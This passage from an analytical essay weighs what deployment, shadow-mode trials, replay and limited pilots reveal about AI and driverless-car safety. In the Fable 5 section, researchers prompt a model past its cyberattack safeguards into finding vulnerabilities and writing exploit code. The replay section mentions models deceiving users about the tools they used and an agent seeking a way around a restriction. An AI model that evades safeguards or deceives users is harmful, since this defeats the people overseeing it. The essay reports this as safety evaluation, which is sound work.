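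Senior staff at Cruise knew about the dragging by the next day, when the company began meeting regulators. Its first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play it, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

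Cruise repaired the fault in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars to install new software meant to keep a car still after such a crash. But GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, so the fix had little chance to protect anyone. Regulators had the power to make other companies check for the same behaviour, but could use it only once they knew the car had moved.

Aviation deals with the reluctance to report incidents by protecting the people who report them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

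The Federal Aviation Administration responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA, which has no power to punish them, removes names from the reports and passes the warnings on to the whole industry. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, so a similar scheme would not have shielded Cruise, but it would suit near misses like the ones in Austin.

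Nobody can use the scheme to work out how often a mistake happens, because pilots choose what to report. It also depends on a person who was there and has a licence to protect. When a driverless car goes past a bus, the nearest equivalent is an engineer who reads the logs and whose employer may not want the incident made public. An AI version would have to protect that engineer, or a nurse who notices that a sepsis alarm keeps missing cases.

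### Repairs that take time or fail to spread

Even a willing company may not have a remedy ready. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo first responded by restricting its own cars that same day, keeping them away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

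A developer can also lack the motivation to fix a problem, as OpenAI did when it gave good user ratings more weight than testers' doubts about its GPT-4o update. Waymo had a stronger incentive to fix the bus fault because it faced police citations, a federal investigation and possible legal action by a school district.

A repair can work for one version of a problem and miss another, as happened with Waymo's cars at freeway roadworks (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Some had failed to recognise the zone, or had prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted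 freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway trips on June 25.

This was the same company, with the same cars, a month apart. Another operator would have had even less information, because a recall notice describes a fault in a few sentences, without the data or code behind the fix. Waymo's competitors can read that its cars misjudged cones, but they would still have to find out whether their own cars do.

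### Fixing Claude Fable 5 while it was withdrawn

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt it into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government put export controls on the model that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

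Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, while the model was unavailable. The new classifier stops the technique that Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding than the old one did. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users had the model back the next day.

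Researchers at a large partner company found the weakness after release, despite a month in which Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these safeguards. Supporters of learning from use can cite this in their favor, but giving a few such teams access before release might have been enough to find it. Once Anthropic had the report, it needed no public use to build the fix. But it could learn how often the new classifier annoyed programmers only by restoring their access.

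The severity of the weakness is disputed. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. When the suspension began, the company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, it argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". If Anthropic is right, the suspension was a poor way to set priorities, but it still shows that a developer can repair a known fault while the model is switched off.

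It is less certain that one company's discovery will reach the others. Anthropic is drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious such a weakness is, and it has opened a programme for outside researchers to report new ones. A shared scale could help companies learn from each other's discoveries, as airlines did not from the United crew's near miss in 1974. The scale was still a proposal in mid-2026.

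### Small updates and new models

Trager objects that iterative deployment suits frequent small changes. His objection concerns whether lessons from one model carry over to the next. He also told Nolan that he was not convinced by OpenAI's view that the impact would differ little between systems. If he is right, years of experience with an old model may not be a good guide to how a new one will fail.

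The school bus case supports him in one respect. Waymo could date the trouble to a single release and knew that this release had changed the cars' predictions, so its engineers had an obvious place to look. A new language model can differ from its predecessor in training data, size and methods all at once, so when it fails in a new way, the developer has far more possible causes to check. The case also shows that small steps can be unsafe, because the August release was a regular update and still caused cars to pass stopped buses.

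His objection is weaker for knowledge outside the model. OpenAI can reuse the tests and the monitor it built for its long-running model, even if the next model is very different. Anthropic could likewise adapt its classifier, which is separate from the model. But a large jump between models makes the track record unreliable. A million safe conversations with one model are weak evidence about its successor, just as Waymo's safe miles before August 2025 did not predict what its cars would do around school buses in September.

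### Which failures someone must report

Driving has the longest-standing reporting duties. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes since 2014. NHTSA has required it nationally since 2021, though it amended its order in 2025 to exclude many minor crashes. But the order does not require companies to report their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily. Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough for a police report in the years that Teoh's team studied, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that was many for the distance its cars drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates therefore cover only the operators that publish their mileage.

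Researchers who try to work around this gap get rough answers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides 39 incidents from a public database by the 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies reported to California from December 2020 to November 2024. That gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. But some incidents happened outside California, and some were near misses or software faults that a human driver would never report to the police.

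Reporting duties for general-purpose AI are newer and mainly cover the worst cases. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These include catastrophes, stolen models that lead to injury or death, and models that escape their developer's control and hurt someone. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Anthropic also agreed to report malicious use to the government when Fable 5 returned, according to the law firm Steptoe.

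None of these rules would have caught the sepsis model's misses. US law requires makers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but Epic's model was used without clearance as a device. Even when a maker is required to report, someone first has to notice that the software contributed to the harm.

The second premise therefore depends heavily on who monitors the system for failures and to whom they must report them. A hospital that let AI clear X-rays alone for ten years, without following up the patients it sent home, would have used the system extensively but have little idea how many cancers it had missed. A hospital that kept its radiologists in charge and recorded every disagreement could learn more about the same system. Use without reporting puts people at risk and teaches very little, so a restriction slows learning about safety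 only if someone would have recorded the failures and passed them on.

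## Shadow mode and replay: learning while people still decide

The argument's third premise is that nothing short of full use gives the same knowledge. Shadow mode, in which a system runs on live cases while people still make the decisions, is a good test of this premise because it comes close to real use without directly exposing anyone to the system's errors.

### A silent trial from start to finish

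*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a shadow-mode test, called a silent trial in medicine, of a model that reads kidney scans. The model was trained to predict which babies with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that happens when urine does not drain properly, would need surgery. The swelling often goes away by itself, so doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans for several years to find out which babies need an operation, and may add tests that involve needles, catheters and radiation. The team hoped the model would spare babies who didn't need surgery some of these tests.

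The model did well on old scans that the team had held back from training, with an AUROC of 0.90.

The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Doctors treated new patients as usual, while a separate research team ran the same patients' scans through the model and recorded its predictions, which the doctors never saw. The researchers later compared the predictions with which children had gone on to surgery. Across 523 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model marked every kidney as obstructed.

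The next step in a silent trial is to decide whether to proceed, and the team stopped to find out why the score was low. The new patients were younger than those in the training data, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main problem was the image format. The training scans were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team converted the new scans to JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85.

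The researchers then retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. This time the AUROC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. The team also checked the results by sex, ultrasound machine and postcode, and found that the model caught at least 90% of the obstructed kidneys in every group that had any. The team's next stage was a trial in which doctors would see the predictions.

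Tests on old records had missed this failure. The team found it, fixed it and confirmed the fix on new patients without any doctor acting on a wrong prediction, so the third premise is false for this kind of fault.

### Silent trials in other hospitals

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a project in Britain's National Health Service in which staff ran an AI system on chest X-rays in shadow mode and reviewed its hidden outputs later. They used the findings to choose the system's settings and to prepare its safety case, the document that explains why a hospital considers a system safe enough to use. A California hospital may still do roughly the same under Assembly Bill 1979.

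The drop from old records to live cases is sometimes smaller than it was for the kidney model. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent run in 2025 of a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Over 884 notes, it scored 0.76 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses real cases or raises false ones. This was lower than its score on old records, which the researchers had expected because the patients and the way doctors wrote notes had changed. The system matched human reviewers on the severity of side effects in 62% of notes.

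How much a hospital learns depends on how it runs the trial. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed silent trials worldwide and found that researchers varied widely in how they ran them and what they measured, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some researchers used measures of no clinical value, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both this review and the kidney trial, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

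Silent trials also raise ethical problems. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that they complicate informed consent. The hidden system may also correctly flag a patient who is developing sepsis before her doctors notice. The better the system is, the harder it is to justify withholding its warnings, so a silent trial should run no longer than necessary.

### When one mistake leads to the next

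In shadow mode, self-driving car companies can run new software in a car that a person is driving and record where the software would have steered or braked differently. This can reveal, for example, that the software failed to notice a cyclist. But it is much weaker evidence of how the software would drive. Suppose the software would have drifted slightly towards the kerb. The person keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the software never has to recover from its own drift.

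Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can matter. They studied programs that learn a task by copying an expert. Suppose the task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the program's error rate, meaning how often it chooses a different action from the expert's, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Their result is:

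cost of the program ≤ cost of the expert + εT²

The total loss can grow with the square of the task's length, T, because one mistake can lead to more. At each step, the program has a chance ε of making its first error. That error may put it in a situation it has never seen, where it may do badly at every remaining step, so an error near the start can add almost T to the total loss. Adding up these possible losses over all T steps, each multiplied by ε, gives roughly half of εT².

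For an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the extra loss is at most 0.001 × 100², or 10. If each error affected only one step, the total would be 0.1.

This is a worst case, and errors grow more slowly in many tasks. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that they can grow this fast. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. When the program is always given the correct previous item, it makes one error in a thousand predictions. When it uses its own previous answer instead, their formula gives about 4.7 errors in 100 steps.

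A shadow trial of a driving system also measures ε in situations that a human driver created, so even a very low rate of disagreement is consistent with a wide range of results once the software is driving. For the same reason, an offline driving score, which compares the software's choices with a person's recorded choices, may be a poor guide to how well the software drives.

Ross and colleagues also describe a remedy called DAgger. The program first learns from the expert. It then performs the task itself, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The researchers add her answers to the training data, retrain the program and repeat. If the program's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most one mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

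When u is about 1, the example above comes to 0.1 instead of 10. But u is this small only if the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, as a driver can by steering back after drifting a little. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as hitting someone can, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

For long tasks, this partly supports the third premise, because someone has to let the system act, but it doesn't show that the system must act on the public. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it beat earlier methods and no one could get hurt. The method also lets the expert keep control part of the time in the early rounds, when the program makes the most mistakes. A good simulator or a car with a safety driver could serve the same purpose, although a simulator helps only to the extent that it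 behaves like the real road.

For short tasks, the problem almost disappears. Reading one X-ray is a single step, so T is 1 and both formulas give roughly ε. How the system reads one patient's X-ray doesn't change what the next patient's looks like. A model like the one OpenAI paused in 2026 is at the other extreme. That model worked alone for hours, and its earlier actions kept creating the situations it faced later.

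### Outcomes that nobody sees

People running a silent trial also have to establish whether the human or the system was right. Sometimes they can't, because they see outcomes only for the option the human chose. When a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court, so nobody can say whether a system that would have released him was wrong. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

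With chest X-rays, how much the hospital learns depends on what the radiologist decided.

| Radiologist | Hidden AI system | What happens to the patient | What the hospital learns about the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Suspicious | Further tests | Whether its suspicion was right |
| Suspicious | Clear | Further tests | Whether it would have missed a disease |
| Clear | Suspicious | Goes home | Little, unless the patient comes back ill or someone checks again |
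| Clear | Clear | Goes home | Little, unless the patient comes back ill |

A hospital that wants to let AI clear patients alone should worry most about patients whom the system would send home but the radiologist would not. A silent trial can count the cancers that the system would miss in this group, because the radiologist orders further tests. It can't count cancers that both miss. It also can't confirm a cancer that only the system spotted, unless the hospital pays for a second look at patients whom its radiologists have cleared.

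The kidney trial had this problem too. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery to relieve an obstruction. If surgeons operated on a kidney that would have healed by itself, a prediction of surgery would still have counted as correct. The final score of 0.91 therefore measures how well the model predicted what surgeons did, and it is good evidence about what the children needed only if the surgeons usually chose well.

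Some tasks avoid most of this difficulty. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The hospital stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024 without showing them to clinicians, and compared them with the actual stays. Every prediction could be checked this way, although doctors' discharge decisions still affected how long patients stayed.

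In other cases, statistics can supply some of the missing evidence. *AI as an intervention* recommends pairing silent trials with off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened under a different way of deciding. This works when doctors have made different choices for similar patients. If every surgeon operates on a certain kind of kidney, the records contain no cases where such a patient waited, so someone would have to try waiting to learn whether it is safe.

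### Nobody reacts to a hidden output

In a silent trial, radiologists don't see the AI system's answers, so the trial can't show whether they would rely on those answers, dispute them or grow tired of them. *High Time for Pathology AI* accepts that a silent trial can test a system's accuracy, speed and technical reliability on incoming cases. But such a trial can't directly show whether the system would save pathologists time, because that depends on how much they trust the answers and how often they check them.

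Hospital staff can use a silent trial to estimate how often an alarm would sound and how many of the warnings would be false, according to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*. But they can't use it to find out whether nurses would start ignoring the alarm after a month.

Even after a hospital starts showing staff the system's outputs, their behaviour can be hard to interpret. If doctors nearly always follow the system's advice, the advice may be good or the doctors may have stopped thinking about it. A successful warning may also be recorded as a false alarm, for example when a nurse treats a patient early because of a sepsis alarm and the patient never becomes seriously ill. Hospitals can address these problems by comparing patients treated with and without the system, assigned at random where possible, but this requires staff to see its outputs.

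In the Thai eye clinics, a silent trial would have counted the photographs that Google's software rejected. It would not have shown nurses retaking them, because the nurses wouldn't have known about the rejections. A silent trial also wouldn't reveal deliberate misuse, because people can't probe a system whose answers they never see. Spammers adapted to GPT-3 because they could see what it wrote.

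Under Assembly Bill 1979, hospitals can fill some of this gap by showing their radiologists the system's answers and studying how they respond. The hospitals still can't learn how carefully staff would follow up patients whom no radiologist has checked.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

A chatbot usually has no human expert working beside it, so OpenAI has developed a different substitute, called Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues take real conversations between users and an older model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another AI model checks it for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is out, they run the same check on its real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

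The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from producing hateful content to deceiving users about the tools a model had used.

Replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard tests, but this is based on only 13 cases, all involving banned content. When Williams and colleagues included changes smaller than 1.5-fold, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the standard tests in 16 (59%).

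Replay can also forecast how often a model will misbehave, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was just as accurate overall. Replay was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

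GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator about 21 times as often as replay had predicted, which was the largest error. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the test set-up and the live product, which they say they have since reduced. With a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

That remaining error measures how far off the forecasts were because users had changed what they asked. It is smaller than supporters of the third premise might expect. People adapt to new models, but between two neighbouring versions of ChatGPT they didn't adapt enough to make old conversations useless for forecasting. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming this would hold for a model with substantially new abilities.

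All of this comes from OpenAI staff studying OpenAI's products. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance, then revised them after its release but before looking at the results. After looking, they corrected two errors that had both favoured their method. They deserve credit for publishing the corrections, but the final comparison was no longer blind.

### Replay for models that take actions

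Replay shares the main weakness of shadow mode because it tests one reply at a time in conversations that an older model helped create. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That may be true of ordinary chat, but a model that edits files and sends requests changes the conditions it will face next. If OpenAI let an unreleased model take such actions on live systems, the test could leak data or cause damage.

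Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the results of each action. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. At first, when GPT-5.4 had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past results and read-only access to some services. With these additions, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

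Simulating the surroundings partly solves the problem that Ross and Bagnell described, because the simulation responds to what the new model does. But the record of the original task helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, such as looking for a way around a restriction where the old model stopped and asked.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure failures that happen less than about once in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs stress tests.

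### Roles with nothing to replay

Replay can do some of the work of learning from a new release, but only if there are records from earlier releases. OpenAI could forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour because millions of people had already talked to earlier models. There were no such conversations to replay before its first chatbot, and there are none for the first AI system in a role that only people have held.

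Records from elsewhere can help with forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. Replaying WildChat also predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than chance. Outside researchers can use these conversations without OpenAI's permission, and a developer entering a new field could borrow records from a similar one.

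How much a restriction slows learning here depends on whether the role produces usable records without AI. Hospitals have archives of X-rays, and an X-ray is the same whoever reads it, so a developer can test a new AI reader on those archives even if the hospital has never used AI. AI therapists are harder to test this way. Illinois reserves therapy for people, so its clinics have no records of patients in treatment with an AI therapist. Transcripts of sessions with human therapists would help somewhat, but they record what patients said to a person, and patients may well tell a machine different things.

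## Limited pilots and sandboxes: what small-scale use can show

A silent trial can't supply the missing records of AI therapy in Illinois, because patients have to talk to the system. If the state ever allows AI therapists, a developer could get its first records from a limited pilot, in which the system treats a capped number of patients.

Unlike shadow mode, a pilot can therefore show how people react to a system and what happens when no professional checks it. It differs from full use mainly in size. The third premise is that nothing short of full use gives the same knowledge, and how far a pilot undermines it depends on how much a small number of cases can show.

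### What a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital in a state without California's law lets an AI system clear 1,000 patients' X-rays by itself. The hospital follows up every patient and finds that the system missed nothing. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the hospital may have been lucky.

If the system fails in a share p of cases, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

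p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, at least one failure would have turned up at least 95% of the time. For the hospital's 1,000 patients, the bound is 0.3%, or 3 missed diseases per 1,000. If the system had failed once in the pilot, the bound would be about 0.47%.

By the same rule, a pilot needs about 3 × m cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in m cases. It would need about 300 patients to find a fault that affects one patient in 100, and about 30 million conversations to find the catastrophe in Williams and colleagues' example, which occurs once in 10 million.

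The rule works only if the pilot's cases resemble the later ones and someone would have noticed a failure.

### When developers fix each failure they find

The 3/n rule assumes that nobody changes the system. Supporters of learning from use expect developers to fix it as they go, so the failure rate should fall. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives an upper limit on the failure rate if developers fix every fault the first time it causes a failure. Britain's nuclear industry, which needed cautious predictions about software, paid for the work.

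Suppose the software starts with N separate faults, and fault number i causes a failure in a share λᵢ of cases. After t cases, the chance that this fault has never caused a failure, and so is still there, is about e^(−λᵢt), where e is the constant 2.718. The fault's expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore

λᵢ × e^(−λᵢt)

A frequent fault contributes little because developers have almost certainly found and fixed it. A very rare fault also contributes little, because it seldom causes a failure. The contribution is largest when λᵢ = 1/t, which calculus confirms by setting the derivative to zero. At that point it equals 1/(e·t). No single fault can contribute more than this, so all N faults together give

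expected failure rate after t cases ≤ N/(e·t)

With 100 faults, the failure rate is at most about 1 in 270 after 10,000 cases and 1 in 27,000 after a million. The table shows what happens to three faults in a pilot of 10,000 cases.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it survives the pilot | Its expected contribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 cases | Almost none | Almost none |
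| 1 in 10,000 cases | 37% | About 1 in 27,000 cases |
| 1 in a million cases | 99% | About 1 in a million cases |

The pilot removes the common fault and almost certainly misses the rarest one. How much that matters depends on what the rare fault does, since the formula counts failures but ignores their severity. A fatal dose given to one patient in a million may be a reason not to deploy the system, while a misspelled name at the same rate is a nuisance.

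Under the formula, most of the improvement comes early, which also favours small pilots. The second 10,000 cases lower the bound from about 1 in 270 to 1 in 540, while the tenth 10,000 lower it only from about 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 2,700. A hospital that stopped its pilot after 100,000 cases would have removed most of the everyday failures, and further use would bring much slower progress.

In practice, developers don't fix every fault the first time it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield find that if a fault must cause d failures before developers can diagnose it, the bound rises to N·d/(e·t). A team that needs to see ten failures from each fault therefore needs ten times as much exposure to reach the same bound as a team that needs only one.

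The formula also assumes that people keep using the software in the same way. Bishop and Bloomfield checked their theory against field data from telephone switching equipment and found that failures became more frequent again after long use. They attributed this to new sites, where different settings and patterns of calls probably triggered faults that the older sites had not. In effect, each new kind of use starts with no exposure, so a hospital that extended an X-ray pilot from adults to children would have to count from zero for children.

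The formula was often too pessimistic, though usually by less than a factor of ten. Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a tighter one in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. They expected their original assumptions to fit simple, mass-produced software best, and those assumptions fit AI poorly. Nobody can list the separate faults in a neural network, so N is a guess, and retraining a model to remove one fault may introduce others. For AI, the formula is best read as an illustration of how slowly rare failures disappear even when every repair works.

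### How many miles would prove that a driverless car is safe

This problem is severe for fatal car crashes because they are so rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. It compared the cars with American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013.

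| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars' rate is no higher than people's, if they have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as people's | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The cars' rate is lower than people's, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

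Applying the 3/n rule to a failure rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles gives a test distance of 275 million miles. Driving 11 billion miles would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance and about 500 years to cover the second. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

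Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't prove self-driving cars safe before companies sold them. They recommended adding simulation and other tests, and thought pilots might be an essential step before widespread use. They also wanted regulators to revise their rules on a schedule as pilots produced new evidence.

The distances are much shorter if driverless cars are far safer than people. For a car that is twice as safe, the same formula gives roughly 1.1 billion miles for deaths but only about 16 million for injuries. A company could drive 16 million miles in a pilot covering one or two cities, so a limited pilot can provide good evidence about injuries long before there is much evidence about deaths.

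Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the smallest distance in the deaths column. But the distance in the table assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, even if other drivers caused them. It also assumes that the system doesn't change. A mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends RAND's conclusion but points out this assumption. Waymo has updated its software many times, so some of its miles are evidence about earlier versions of the system.

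A single city provides much less evidence about how rarely the cars kill people. Waymo has driven 8.6 million driverless miles in Atlanta. Even if none of them involved a death, by the 3/n rule the death rate could still be as high as 35 per 100 million miles, about 32 times the human rate that RAND used.

The third premise is right that full use can reveal what a pilot misses. Full use would expose rare faults sooner, but only after they had done the harm that people wanted to avoid. A fault that killed someone once in a billion miles would have about a 1% chance of appearing in a pilot of 10 million miles. American drivers cover nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so if every car in the country had the fault, it would kill about eight people a day until someone found and fixed it.

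### How large a pilot should be

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) argues that adopting AI and rejecting it are not the only options. He recommends small experiments that can reveal harms while people can still limit the damage, and wants governments to find ways to make adoption easier to undo.

Guerreiro and colleagues built a model to work out how large such an experiment should be. In the first of two periods, a developer releases an AI system to μ users. The chance that this produces useful information about the system's harms is

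(μ/κ)^α

where κ is the smallest number of users that guarantees information. The exponent α is less than 1 and determines how much a small pilot can reveal. A pilot at 1% of the full scale κ has a 63% chance of producing information if α is 0.1, but only a 10% chance if α is 0.5. If α is close to zero, almost any pilot is as good as full use, and the third premise is false.

The model doesn't specify a value for α, so it can't be used to determine whether small pilots work. Its requirement that α be less than 1 also favours small pilots, because it makes the first users the most informative. That assumption doesn't hold for rare failures, since the thousandth patient is as likely to reveal one as the first. If κ cases would give a 95% chance of seeing such a failure, a pilot with 1% as many cases would have only about a 3% chance. The model suits questions such as whether users understand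 an AI system's advice, which a few dozen people may be enough to answer.

The best size for a pilot also depends on what the information is worth. Guerreiro and colleagues define a ratio, Λ, which divides the expected later benefit of a better-informed decision by the expected net harm of adding one more user now. If N is the whole population, the best pilot, as a share of κ, is

μ/κ = (α × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

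or the full κ if the formula gives more than 1. Suppose that only full use guarantees information, so κ = N, and that Λ is 0.5. If α is 0.5, the best pilot covers about 6% of the population and has a 25% chance of producing information. If α is 0.1, it covers less than 4% and has a 72% chance.

A developer left to itself would choose a larger pilot than this, because it bears only part of the harm to other people and, the model assumes, is more optimistic about the risks. Making developers pay for harm afterwards doesn't fully correct this, because an optimist expects to pay little. A tax based on a developer's beliefs about the risks would also fail, because the regulator can't observe those beliefs and the developer could pretend to be more worried than it is.

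The economists therefore recommend a policy in two stages.

1. The regulator estimates the benefits and harms of full release. If the expected benefits are larger, it allows full release at once. Otherwise, it requires a pilot and caps the number of users.
2. After the pilot, the regulator uses the results to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

A system can fail the second stage even if its pilot went fairly well, because the regulator may still be so unsure how harmful the system is that the remaining risk justifies withdrawal. The pilot can also mislead, because harms in the first period may differ from long-run harms. The model allows for this difference, but a regulator that has seen only six months of use may not know how large it is.

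The policy also depends on being able to undo a release. If a release can't be undone, the best policy in the model is to skip the pilot and have the regulator approve or forbid the system based on what it already knows. The model also leaves out the fixed cost of setting up a pilot, such as hiring staff and getting approval. The economists acknowledge that with such costs, some systems would be best neither tested nor released.

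### Driverless permits in San Francisco

California has used a version of this policy for driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public. A separate commission decides when companies may charge passengers.

Cruise had passed through all these steps by August 2023, when the commission allowed it and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The commission approved the expansion over the city's objections, even though firefighters had recorded dozens of cases during the earlier steps in which driverless cars got in their way. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

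In this case, limited use revealed the problem and people outside the companies documented it, but the regulator gave its approval before anyone had solved it. More miles of driving would not have corrected that decision. The economists' second stage protects people only if the regulator is willing to withhold approval when the evidence is bad.

The earlier steps did not reveal that a Cruise car might drag a pedestrian trapped under it, as one did that October. A small fleet could easily have driven for years without such an unusual crash. Cruise could have looked for the fault by simulating what its cars would do after hitting someone.

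### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as evidence that a company might restrict a release to learn about risks to society. Many people thought this implausible when the group first presented its paper. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to a limited group of organisations before any wider release, largely so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had equally good tools.

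This kind of pilot can show how well a model finds vulnerabilities and how quickly people can repair them. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because an engineer protecting her own company's software has little reason to behave like an attacker. Anthropic could reduce this problem by asking some partners to attack the model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers later did with Fable 5.

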